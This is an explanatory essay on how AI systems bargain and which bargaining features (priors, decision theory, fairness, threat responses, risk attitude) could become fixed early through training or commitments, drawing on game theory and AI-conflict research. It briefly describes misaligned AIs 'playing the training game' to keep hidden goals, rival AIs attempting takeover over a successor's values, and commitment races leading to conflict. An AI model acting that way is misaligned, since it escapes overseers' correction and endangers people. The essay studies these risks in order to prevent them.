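# Which features of an AI system's bargaining behavior could become fixed early

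## What a bargaining problem is, and five features that decide how an AI handles it

Bargaining is how parties settle who gets what when all of them would gain from an agreement but each prefers a different one. A buyer and a seller may bargain over the price of a house, a union and an employer over wages, or two companies over a settlement to avoid a trial. AI systems have begun to bargain for people, and AI developers have begun to ask how the systems should do it. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has consulted law firms about how an AI agent can stay loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests.

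凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026) describes an experiment in September 2026 in which some Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade books for them. Each employee gave an agent a ranked list of books, and the agents then pitched, haggled and swapped in a virtual market. Agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books lower on their lists so that every agent would get one.

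In that market, a line in the prompt set the bargaining style, and another line could have changed it. Other influences on an AI system's bargaining go deeper than the prompt, such as what it expects of other agents or what it counts as a fair share. Some of these could become fixed early, meaning that training or an early commitment sets them and the system does not later revise them, even where more thought would have led it to a different conclusion.

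### Bargaining in the broad sense

The economist Thomas Schelling used "bargaining" to mean much more than haggling. He wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations," because each party's success depends to an important degree on what the other decides to do. Parties can bargain by maneuver, without making an offer, as when an army occupies or evacuates strategic ground or a driver takes the right of way from a taxi. Schelling concentrated on the part of bargaining where a better deal for one party means a worse deal for the other, such as deciding which of two dynamite trucks backs up when they meet on a road wide enough for one. He set aside the part where the parties look for arrangements that help them both.

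*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out the standard formal description of bargaining, which consists of the set of all feasible agreements and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. An agreement is efficient if no other feasible agreement would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. A bargaining problem is a situation in which agents prefer different efficient outcomes and lose something if they fail to agree. Schelling saw that the logic of such a situation doesn't determine which deal the parties reach, because in every deal that they all prefer to no deal, at least one party would have accepted less, and the other party knows that.

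AI systems could bargain over many things. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists the division of computing power among stakeholders, legal settlements, compensation for AI systems' labor, and the model spec (a document that sets out how a model should behave) of a successor that several parties train jointly. In the last case, two developers might both gain from pooling their resources in a single system, but each want it to have their own values. If they fail to agree, they might decide not to collaborate, or they might do something far worse. In an example from *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, two agents that cannot agree on a successor's values each attempt to take over.

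In DiGiovanni's model, the agents either arrive at compatible demands and split the resource, or lock in incompatible ones, such as 50% for one and 70% for the other. If their demands are incompatible, each falls back on its outside option, which may be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict.

### How this differs from a prisoner's dilemma

Discussions of cooperation often begin with the prisoner's dilemma, which is different from a bargaining problem. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses a version in which two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does (0 against −1, or −2 against −3), so both defect. But they agree on the remedy, because both would be better off if both cooperated.

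Software agents that can read each other's code can avoid mutual defection, an idea that *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) traces to the literature on "program equilibrium". Each agent submits a program that cooperates if and only if the other's program will do the same. Neither agent can then defect while the other cooperates. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, so both cooperate.

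Conditional promises help less in a bargaining problem. An agent can promise to settle if the other settles, but it must also name the terms, which are what the two disagree about. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay on how AI systems might come into conflict, describes prisoner's dilemmas and similar problems as posed by nature, so that more capable agents can expect to engineer them away, whereas bargaining problems are posed by other agents, who may grow more capable at the same time. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, according to the essay. If players can randomize jointly, even a prisoner's dilemma contains something to bargain over, since one player could hold out for a lottery that sometimes lets it defect alone but still leaves the other better off than mutual defection would.

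A good record in prisoner's dilemmas is poor evidence of how an AI trained on them will bargain. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that research on learning agents has mostly used environments with a single cooperative outcome that everyone can recognize. They took algorithms that learn to cooperate in such environments and ran them on bargaining problems. The algorithms failed when separately trained agents had settled on different ways of cooperating. The test environments were small (a repeated two-by-two game and a grid world with coins), so the result shows that this failure can happen but is little evidence of how often it would happen in large systems.

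### The Hard/Flexible game

A small game shows where an agent's features make a difference. Two agents divide 100 units of something both want, such as computing time. Each picks one of two policies, Hard or Flexible, before learning the other's choice. An agent that picks Hard insists on 70 and will fight rather than accept less. An agent that picks Flexible asks for 50 but will accept 30 if the other insists on 70. The table gives the agent's own payoff first and the other's second.

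| | Other plays Hard | Other plays Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Hard** | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| **Agent plays Flexible** | 30, 70 | 50, 50 |

This is a form of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head toward each other to see who swerves. It also resembles the Nash demand game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes both games in a set for testing language models. In its version of the demand game, the players simultaneously name their shares of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the demands total more than 100. Demands of 70 and 50 would leave both with nothing. In our example, though, Flexible has a fallback and retreats to 30.

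Let p be the probability, in the agent's own estimate, that the other plays Hard. Suppose also that the agent is risk-neutral, so that a gamble is worth its average to it. Then:

- Hard yields 70 with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, an average of 70 − 70p.
- Flexible yields 30 with probability p and 50 otherwise, an average of 50 − 20p.

Hard has the higher expected payoff when p is below 0.4, because 70 − 70p is then greater than 50 − 20p. An agent that puts p at 0.3 expects 49 from Hard and 44 from Flexible. If it puts p at 0.5, it expects 35 from Hard and 40 from Flexible, so it should choose Flexible.

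An agent's best move here depends on this estimate, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma defecting is best at every value of p. If the other agent is sure to play Hard, the best reply is Flexible (30 beats 0), and if it is sure to play Flexible, the best reply is Hard (70 beats 50). The 70/30 and 30/70 outcomes are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its move alone, but each agent prefers a different one. The even split is also efficient, but either agent could gain by switching to Hard if the other stayed Flexible. In a third equilibrium, each agent plays Hard 40% of the time. Both then play Hard and get nothing in 16% of encounters, and each averages 42, which is 8 less than it would get from an even split.

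The threshold depends on the stakes. If each side loses 50 units in a fight instead of ending up with nothing, Hard is the better choice only when p is below 0.2. A greedier demand raises the threshold. If a fight again leaves each side with nothing, but Hard demands 80 and Flexible still accepts the remaining 20, the threshold is 0.6, because an agent gets so little by giving in.

Suppose both agents put p at 0.3. Both play Hard and get nothing, though neither made an arithmetic mistake. Each took a gamble that was good given its beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. Greater intelligence would not obviously prevent this. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different beliefs and so make incompatible demands. Nor can the agents safely wait to see what the other does, because an agent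 that waits gives up the chance to influence the other's choice by moving first, which can set off a race to commit. In an example from the CLR agenda, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each discovers too late that the other has done the same. According to the essay on rationalist confusions, which also raises concerns about such cases, hard demands should be the exception, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair one.

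Hard works only for an agent that really would fight. An agent that would settle for 30 if the other proved equally stubborn is actually Flexible. Schelling gives an example of how to make stubbornness real. A man wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at any higher price would then leave him worse off than not buying, and a seller who can see the bet knows this. A commitment is a binding restriction like this on one's own later choices. AI systems might have better commitments available than bets, such as a successor with fixed instructions that others can inspect.

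The Hard/Flexible game leaves out two causes of conflict, hidden information and the inability to commit. Both agents know the size of the pot and how much they would lose in a fight, whereas real parties hide such things and bluff about them. Both agents can also keep any bargain they make. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* treats the two causes separately and illustrates the inability to commit with two countries that draw lots for a holy site. Without a binding arrangement, the loser has no reason to hand over the site. Since the game excludes both causes, its agents end up in conflict only through miscoordination, and their features determine whether that happens.

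### Where the five features enter

Before an agent has evidence about its particular opponent, p is its prior, the probability it starts from. An agent with a prior of 0.3 plays Hard, while an otherwise identical agent with a prior of 0.5 plays Flexible.

The derivation also used the same p for every policy the agent considered. That is reasonable against a stranger, but less clearly so against a copy of the same model. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what a near-identical opponent will choose compares both playing Hard, worth 0, with both playing Flexible, worth 50. It will then play Flexible whatever its prior was. Whether it should reason this way is a question of decision theory, the rule an agent uses to turn its beliefs into a choice.

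An agent's view of what is fair affects how much it demands. Half seems fair here because the two agents are in identical positions. But if one of them had supplied most of the chips, it might think 70 was its fair share while the other still thought 50 was. Their demands would then add up to 120, even though each asked only for what it considered fair.

When its opponent plays Hard, Flexible takes the 30 units. Another agent might refuse, giving up 30 to deny its opponent 70. Once the opponent has committed, refusing leaves both worse off, but an opponent who had foreseen the refusal would have had no reason to play Hard. Refusals like this raise the issue of threats, which are declared plans to harm another party unless it complies, even though carrying them out also harms the one making them. An agent needs a way to respond to threats and a policy on whether to make them.

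The last feature is the agent's attitude to risk, which determines how it weighs the chance of a fight against a safe 30 or 50. In the averages, the seventieth unit is worth as much as the first, so the threshold of 0.4 holds only for a risk-neutral agent.

### The same demand from different causes

If an AI system insists on 70, an observer cannot tell from the demand alone which feature produced it. The system may expect nearly everyone to yield. It may be facing a copy of itself and ignoring that fact. It may believe that 70 is its fair share. It may refuse to concede because it treats every concession as an invitation to further threats, or it may like taking risks.

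More observation does not always reveal a player's motives. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) shows this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of a pot and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Suppose a responder rejects every offer below 20% of the pot. It may dislike unfair treatment, or it may be building a reputation that will bring better offers later. Clifton gives each motive a weight. One model uses 0.15 for fairness and 0.05 for reputation, and a rival model swaps the two. Only the sum of the weights affects the responder's decisions, so both models fit any record of past games equally well.

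Fairness-minded and reputation-minded responders behave differently when both sides know there will be no further rounds, because reputation is then worthless. The fairness-minded responder accepts any offer above 15% of the pot, and the reputation-minded one accepts anything above 5%. A proposer who is 90% confident that the responder cares about reputation will therefore offer just over 5%, expecting an average share of about 85.5%, compared with about 85% from offering just over 15%. If the responder cares about fairness, it refuses and both get nothing. Clifton chose the numbers to produce this failure, but no amount of data from the earlier games would have prevented it.

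The features also differ in how a system acquires them and in what could later change them. Some could be set on purpose. DiGiovanni's examples of early, partial commitments include training a successor to follow a particular decision theory and writing norms of impartial bargaining into a model spec that others can audit. Experience may correct a poor prior, since opponents who keep fighting back are evidence about p. But those fights are not evidence that an agent's idea of a fair share is mistaken. The CLR agenda describes attitudes to decision theory as also not self-correcting.

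So a developer who looks only at the demands may misjudge what training has achieved. Two systems could both play Flexible in every test, one because it estimates p at 0.5 and the other because it treats half as fair and would not ask for more. After a run of Flexible opponents, the first system's estimate drops below 0.4 and it starts to play Hard, while the second keeps asking for 50.

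## How a feature gets fixed, and what reflection would need to change it

If a system keeps asking for half because it thinks half is fair, whether anything could change its mind depends partly on how it came to think so. Training can instill a feature. An agent can also bind itself before it has thought enough about how to bargain. Designers can also build a system without some ability, such as the ability to prove its commitments to others, which limits what it can do later.

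Reflection, meaning later and less hurried reasoning by the AI or its overseers about how the AI should bargain, faces a different obstacle in each case. A habit from training may shape the reasoning used to examine it. A commitment can outlast the reasons for it. An agent that lacks an ability may see what it should do but be unable to do it.

### Training

Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, points out that a system's priors and decision rules may exist only implicitly in what it has learned to do. Developers would then have to influence them indirectly, through the rewards, the training environment and limits on what the system can learn. A prior could also be determined by accident, through the random starting values of the network's weights or the mix of agents that the system happened to train against. A habit of refusing low offers might come from imitating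 people who refuse them.

Failed deals reduce a system's reward in training, so it usually ends up bargaining well with the kind of agent it trained with. Bargaining is more likely to fail when it meets a system from another developer. Suppose two developers each train a system against opponents that play Hard 20% of the time. Playing Hard then earns 56 on average and playing Flexible earns 46, so both systems learn to play Hard. Both do well in training but get nothing when they meet each other.

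Training can also change a system's opinions about how to make decisions. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behavior more likely. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from China, on games against copies of itself. The model became more sympathetic to causal decision theory (CDT), which tells an agent to choose the act with the best causal effects. The shift appeared in abstract discussion as well as in the games. The experimenters designed the games to produce the effect with few resources, and they have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training.

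Developers can retrain a system, so a feature that training instills is not necessarily permanent. The Kimi experimenters acknowledge that training for the desired views might easily override the shift they produced. But someone has to notice the feature and want to change it while retraining still works, and nobody has a reason to look for a prior that never caused trouble in tests.

### Committing too early

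In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and it will usually give in to credible threats itself. In a game of Chicken between two of them, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Being first depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on clock time, because a commitment cannot influence an agent that has not learned of it.

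The Hard/Flexible game shows how strong the incentive to commit early can be. Suppose an agent can either commit to Hard now, without knowing whether the other agent has already done so, or wait and think. It is sure that if it waits, the other will commit first and leave it with 30. Committing now brings 70 if the other has not yet committed and nothing if it has. If q is the probability that the other has already committed, committing now is worth 70 − 70q on average, which is more than 30 whenever q is below 4/7, or about 57%. So an agent that sees an even chance that the other has already committed will still commit, because doing so brings 35 on average. If the other agent reasons the same way, both end up with nothing.

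Kokotajlo grants that an agent will weigh the advantages of committing early against the benefits of learning and thinking more. But the race pushes it to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, so it may then be less wise than the people who built it, at least in some ways that matter. For example, two AI systems might think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullying heavily. If their ideas of bullying differ slightly, they could go to war when they meet many years later. Kokotajlo offers this as a possibility, not as the default outcome, and describes the essay's claims as weakly held.

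*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, tried to dissolve the problem by arguing that an agent can resist influence if it commits before simulating the other agent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thinks the proposal might work in a weaker sense, by stopping a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

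### How partial commitments narrow later choices

An agent need not commit to everything at once. In DiGiovanni's June 2026 model of AI bargaining, two agents, Alice and Bob, each eventually settle on a single program, a procedure that determines what the agent will demand and what it will do if bargaining fails. The program's inputs include information about the other agent's program. The model divides the encounter at time T, when both agents first know which program the other has committed to.

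After T, the programs do the bargaining. In DiGiovanni's simplified example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than 50% and fights if they disagree. A program can therefore respond to the other side and do some strategic thinking. But Alice has already chosen it, so any reflection has to take place before T or inside the program.

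Before T, each agent can do one of three things at any moment:

- It can commit to a constraint on the program it will use, make the constraint verifiable and try to tell the other agent, possibly with some delay.
- It can open or close a channel through which it would learn about the other's commitments. (It may prefer not to look, because a counterpart may demand more of an agent that looked first, as DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo “equilibrium”*.)
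- It can prepare, by thinking longer or by developing new abilities.

A constraint can leave most of the program open. Alice might hand her remaining decisions to a successor, or resolve to follow a particular decision theory, and settle on a program only after she has learned more. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent might want some of these partial commitments early, before it becomes capable of more advanced ones. In this model, even a resolution to follow updateless decision theory (acting on the policy that looked best before the evidence arrived) is a commitment. So an agent may fix one of its bargaining features early rather than a particular demand.

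A constraint permanently rules out some programs. Suppose Alice first commits never to accept less than 50 of the 100 units, and then learns that Bob has committed to Hard. She can no longer take the 30 units that Flexible would have given her, so she gets nothing. Had she committed only to a decision theory, she could still have taken the 30, provided that the theory recommended it. With the looser commitment, she loses less if she has misjudged Bob, but he has less reason not to demand 70.

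In an example from Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60%. The agenda describes an escape clause that each AI could add to withdraw the demand if the other turns out to have made an incompatible one. But an AI might leave the clause out because it expects the other to exploit it by demanding more.

DiGiovanni's model has only two agents, no private information and no commitments that others might doubt. It also leaves out the choices of the AIs' human developers, including whether they train the AIs to be cooperative. Those choices could matter a great deal before T, because an agent's prior and attitude to risk help determine which early commitments it finds attractive.

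### Abilities that designers leave out

In the Hard/Flexible game, agents that could not bind themselves would struggle to reach the even split, because each would be tempted to switch to Hard. Both might conclude on reflection that they should promise to play Flexible, but this would help them little if neither could show that its promise was binding.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* is part of a 2022 sequence of posts by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni on conflict between systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It describes how, early in a takeoff, a period in which AI rapidly becomes much more capable, these systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can design a successor or inspect an opponent's inner workings. Even AIs that could build more transparent successors might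 delay doing so if the work was slow and a rival could exploit the delay.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni list locked-in designs like these as one way AIs could end up in conflicts that their overseers would not endorse on reflection, even if the AIs were trying to do what their overseers wanted. An AI could also unintentionally corrupt its overseers' preferences, or a catastrophe could leave the overseers unable to stop an AI that had misunderstood them.

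A rule can have the same effect as a missing ability. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, developers strictly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody could give that approval, so the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, an added goal of little real importance that draws threats away from what it cares about. The agenda suggests an exception for adopting a surrogate goal when the AI cannot check with humans.

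An AI that cannot make binding commitments avoids the risk of making them too early. On first learning about updatelessness, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have had no means of committing to it. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* similarly warns that greater commitment ability could increase the risk of incompatible commitments, and that more credible commitments could embolden agents to make threats. A designer who leaves out the ability to commit gives up some good agreements but also prevents some bad commitments, and it is hard to know in advance which matters more.

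### What training can shape in time

According to Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, an AI that bargains for people needs to understand what its overseers want at two levels. Their object-level preferences are about outcomes, for instance how much they would give up to avoid a certain war. Their meta-preferences are about the way they would want the AI to think through a hard bargaining problem. Mistakes about meta-preferences are likely to be harder to undo, because an AI that is wrong about when to stop and consult its overseers may never ask them. An AI that underestimates how bad a war would be can still discover its mistake if it knows to consult them before doing anything irreversible.

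Early AIs would not need to have solved bargaining for this to go well. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes the aim as starting them in a "basin of attraction of good bargaining," where they deliberate well enough to avoid catastrophic early commitments and their deliberation does not become corrupted.

A misaligned AI, one whose goals are not those its developers intended, is a harder problem. At some point it may start "playing the training game," doing what training rewards because it understands how training works, whatever its own goals are. After that, rewards may do little to change those goals. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think that before that point developers could still influence coarse traits, such as how much the AI seeks conflict. They are less hopeful about influencing finer ones, such as how cautiously it reasons about commitments.

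They argue that developers may be unable to predict which goal an AI will acquire, because many different goals would fit its early performance. But if developers repeatedly select whichever of several systems earns the most reward, each system gains from lowering the others' rewards. Developers can predict that this will create pressure toward conflict whatever the systems' goals turn out to be, and they can remove that pressure by not rewarding the systems competitively. Similarly, an observer of human evolution might have failed to predict exactly what humans would come to care about, but could perhaps have predicted that they would sometimes want to help or harm each other.

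This is a good reason to avoid competitive rewards, but avoiding them does not guarantee a peaceful AI, because a taste for conflict could come from somewhere else, such as human examples. A trait that an AI acquires toward its training opponents also matters little unless it carries over to new ones. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni acknowledge this, and think the trait is more likely to carry over if the AI trains in several environments with the same pressure, because one general habit is then simpler to learn than a separate habit for each.

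Their pessimism about finer-grained features is less well supported. An agent's decision theory seems about as fine-grained as a feature can be, yet a simple reward in a simple game shifted Kimi's views on decision theory, because agents that reasoned differently earned different rewards. This is an imperfect counterexample, since the experimenters chose games in which the theories recommend different moves, and they measured choices and stated opinions, not the goals of a misaligned AI. But it suggests that how coarse a trait is may matter less than whether having it changes the reward an agent earns.

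### Four questions to ask of each feature

The following questions are a device for comparing the five features, and do not come from the literature as a set.

1. Does training reward act on it?
2. Will ordinary evidence correct it?
3. Would an agent that has it want to keep it?
4. Is there a standard for judging it that does not presuppose it?

Reward acts on a feature when agents that differ in it earn different amounts. If half the opponents in training play Hard, an agent that puts p at 0.3 will earn less than one that puts p at 0.5, so training will favor the higher estimate. But two agents with different ideas of fairness may both split evenly when the parties are in identical positions. They earn the same in every such game, so the reward cannot favor one idea over the other. Something else, perhaps an accident of training, determines which idea a system ends up with, and its developers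 may not find out until it faces a case where the two ideas require different splits.

Ordinary evidence is what an agent picks up from its dealings, such as other agents' moves and its own gains and losses. It can correct a mistaken belief about how often opponents yield, but it may arrive too late, as it does for the two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60%. An agent might correct its mistake over a hundred small bargains, but the same mistake can be disastrous if the first bargain is large.

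An agent with a poor prior has reason to improve it, since accurate predictions help it achieve its goals. An agent that values equal shares for their own sake has no such reason to stop valuing them. If it considers becoming an agent that readily accepts 30, it will expect more unequal deals to follow, and its present values give it reason to avoid those. An agent that has made a binding commitment may come to regret it and still be unable to drop it.

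The last question is meant to catch circular reasoning. Agents can check predictions against what happened, but it is less obvious what independent standard they could use to check ideas of fairness. According to Torges, if two AIs try to agree on a rule or a prior to use in bargaining, any choice will favor one of them over the other. They would then have to bargain over that choice, and again over how to make it. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down." Agents might avoid this by reasoning together about what a good rule requires and accepting any result that both find reasonable enough, but Torges sees no guarantee that development will select for agents that reason this way.

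A feature may well become fixed even if the answer to the question about reward is "no". This can happen when evidence cannot correct the feature, the system that has it wants to keep it, and no independent standard counts against it. In that case, the developers will not have chosen the feature.

### Leaving it to later assistants

One objection is that this problem can wait. If developers build highly capable assistants that try to do what people want, those assistants could research bargaining far faster than people can now. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accept much of this objection. They recommend giving low priority to questions that can wait, and high priority to working out how to use such assistants. But they warn that AI systems might become misaligned beyond correction before they can contribute much to the research. The assistants would also have to avoid locking in a catastrophic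 commitment in the meantime. To help with that, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* proposes an "overseer's manual" on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage.

Torges doubts that even very capable systems could be relied on to settle the matter. Development may already have fixed their priors or their preferences among bargaining rules. Foresight might also make it harder for them to agree. Today's developers know that a war between their systems would be terrible and cannot easily tell which arrangement would favor them in the long run, so they have relatively little to haggle over. Successors that could foresee who would gain from each arrangement would have much more to haggle over. Torges does not assume that today's developers will use this advantage, because in a close race each may lock in its choice before seeing the other's.

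In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to leave several of its conceptual research questions to future AI assistants and proposes benchmarks to determine which tasks people can trust them with. At the time, its researchers found that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off. The agenda says models might soon be able to help with many more tasks, but warns that people often cannot check conceptual work quickly.

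The assistants will also have bargaining features of their own, which could affect their advice. The Kimi experimenters asked their model whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin. It answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training on such games, and in 18 of 20 afterwards. A developer who asked it how a successor should treat its own copies might have received opposite advice before and after the training, and might never have traced the difference to 70 steps on simple games.

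## Expectations about other agents

In the Hard/Flexible game, an agent's choice depends on p, its estimate of how likely the opponent is to play Hard. That estimate combines the agent's beliefs about this particular opponent with its prior about agents in general. The prior also determines how the agent interprets the opponent's moves.

For example, an agent might think that every other agent plays Hard at random a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of agents always play Hard and the rest never do. Either way, it puts p at 0.2 for a stranger and plays Hard. If the stranger also plays Hard, an agent that believes in random play still puts p at 0.2 for the next round, while an agent that believes in fixed types now puts it at 1 and switches to Flexible.

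### Two accurate agents that end up fighting

A prior can be accurate and still lead to conflict. Suppose Alice learned to bargain in a population where 20% of agents play Hard, and Bob learned in one where 30% do. Each has estimated the rate in its own population correctly. Both estimates are below the 40% threshold, so both agents play Hard and get nothing.

The two agents fight because each applies an estimate of one population to an agent from another, and that agent has learned that Hard does better. They would fight even if they pooled their experience and agreed on an estimate of 25%, because each would still expect 52.5 from Hard and 45 from Flexible.

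If Alice works out that Bob will play Hard, she should play Flexible. But Bob can also work out that Alice will play Hard and switch to Flexible himself, and if she expects him to do that, she should go back to Hard. Each further step of reasoning reverses her best choice, so reasoning further helps Alice only if she knows how many steps Bob takes.

Greater capability would not necessarily lead two agents to bargain in the same way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that whether one way of bargaining is more effective than another depends on the mix of counterparts. Two highly capable agents could settle on different methods if they started from different priors or met different counterparts in their early, low-stakes dealings.

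### How stubborn a prior can be

Statisticians often use a Beta distribution to describe how firmly someone holds an estimate like p. An agent with a Beta(a, b) prior behaves as if it had already seen a Hard moves and b Flexible ones. After it sees h more Hard moves and f more Flexible ones, its estimate of p is (a + h) / (a + b + h + f).

Beta(2, 8) and Beta(20, 80) both start at 0.2. Suppose each agent meets an opponent that plays Hard every time:

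- With Beta(2, 8), the estimate is 5/13, or about 0.38, after three rounds and 6/14, or about 0.43, after four. The agent then switches to Flexible.
- With Beta(20, 80), the estimate is still just below 0.4 after 33 rounds. It crosses the threshold after 34, when it reaches 54/134.

The agent gets nothing in each round before it switches, when Flexible would have brought it 30. In total, the Beta(2, 8) agent forgoes 120 units and the Beta(20, 80) agent forgoes 1,020. A less extreme opponent takes longer to recognize. If the opponent plays Hard half the time, the Beta(2, 8) agent's estimate reaches 0.4 after about 20 rounds, and the Beta(20, 80) agent's estimate does so after about 200.

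Beta(20, 80) is a sensible prior for an agent that has watched 100 comparable opponents. It becomes a problem when the agent is just as confident about different kinds of opponents. A developer might not notice, because the two agents behave much alike when opponents play Hard a fifth of the time. To tell them apart, the developer would have to stage a long run of Hard moves.

### The case that evidence corrects priors

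Even the stubborn agent learns eventually, and a theorem makes this point much more general. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players who repeat a game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, starts with its own beliefs about the others' strategies, maximizes its expected utility, and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. If their beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use, the players eventually predict the future course of the game accurately and therefore end up playing an equilibrium of the repeated game. Their initial beliefs don't have to be accurate or the same.

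The compatibility condition is demanding. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) informally describes it as requiring a player's beliefs to contain a "grain of truth," which means giving at least a little weight to the strategies its opponents really use. Both Beta agents fail this condition against an opponent that plays Hard only in reply to Hard. They consider only opponents with a fixed rate of Hard moves, so no amount of data could teach them that this opponent is responding to their moves.

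A player's beliefs are hard to make broad enough to include every opponent it might meet, especially when those opponents are also reasoning about the player. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* shows that this can be done if all the players share a "reflective oracle," an idealized device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. Rival AI systems would have to reason about each other with much weaker tools.

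*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) extends this line of work to language models. It proves that, under mild conditions, separately deployed agents will eventually play an equilibrium of a repeated game without special training, as long as they use Bayesian updating to revise their beliefs about their opponents' strategies and learn in the long run to make the best reply.

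These results support optimism about AI systems that trade with each other every day, but less so about rare, large bargains, because two AIs that fight over a successor's values may not get another chance to bargain. Reaching an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee an even split, since a 70/30 split is an equilibrium too.

### Why an agent might prefer not to look

DiGiovanni considers Kalai and Lehrer's theorem as an objection and replies that what matters is each agent's beliefs about the other's strategy in the bargain at hand. Past behavior may not reveal that strategy. Alice may be unable to forecast Bob's choice from his record, because he based his past decisions on what he then believed about other agents, and he has presumably changed his mind since. The stakes may also have been much lower then, or some authority may have kept order. Alice could learn from a thousand small trades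 how Bob treats a regular customer and still not know what he would risk for control of a successor.

Alice could instead predict what Bob will do by asking what she would do in his place. But DiGiovanni expects rational agents to form several clusters, and thinks only agents in the same cluster would be similar enough to predict each other accurately this way.

Bob might try to remove the uncertainty by looking up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own, then making a compatible demand. But Alice can anticipate this. An agent that looks probably means to adapt to what it finds and is likely to give in to a high demand, so Alice has a reason to write a clause into her program that demands more from anyone who looked. If she can't write one, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as Bob looks.

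The Hard/Flexible game shows how much Bob could lose by looking. If he looks and then makes his best reply, he gets 30 when Alice plays Hard and 70 when she plays Flexible. Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance that she plays Hard. If looking doesn't change that chance, he gets 58 on average by looking, compared with 49 by playing Hard blind. But if looking makes Alice certain to play Hard, he gets only 30. Bob does better playing Hard blind if he thinks looking would raise the chance that Alice plays Hard above 52.5%. Alice has a strong motive to raise it, because against an opponent that sees her move and adapts, she gets 70 by playing Hard and only 30 by playing Flexible.

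In DiGiovanni's next case, Bob chooses his program without knowing Alice's, but the program lowers its initial demand if it clashes with hers. Alice again has a reason to demand more, this time from any program that lowers its demand after a clash. According to DiGiovanni, "renegotiation programs" avoid this problem because they refuse to renegotiate with a counterpart that has raised its demand in response to the offer to renegotiate.

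Finally, Alice and Bob might coordinate by sharing a decision procedure. If each thinks the other reasons in nearly the same way, each might treat its own choice as settling the other's, and both could make a fair demand. But following the same decision theory would not be enough, because they might still model the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their reasoning. Even if they matched in all these respects, they might have different information when they commit.

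DiGiovanni explains why capable agents can't be sure of avoiding clashing demands, but does not claim that clashes are inevitable or that risking conflict is necessarily rational, and does not estimate how often clashes would happen. The argument depends on Alice being able to find out whether Bob has looked or how his program works. Not all information is dangerous. For example, it is unclear why learning only that Alice has offered to join a safe Pareto improvement should leave Bob worse off.

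But when the incentive applies, an agent may turn down evidence it could easily have had. It then has to rely on its prior, however good that evidence was.

### How language models predict other agents

Language models already expect different behavior from people than from other AIs. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, their average is about 50, so the best guess is about 33. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33 guesses 22, and a player who repeats this reasoning indefinitely guesses 0.

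Each model played against humans, other AI models and "AI models like you," 50 times each. Seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, did not distinguish clearly between the opponents. Among the other 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The average guess was slightly lower against "AI models like you" (3.7) than against other AI models (5.4).

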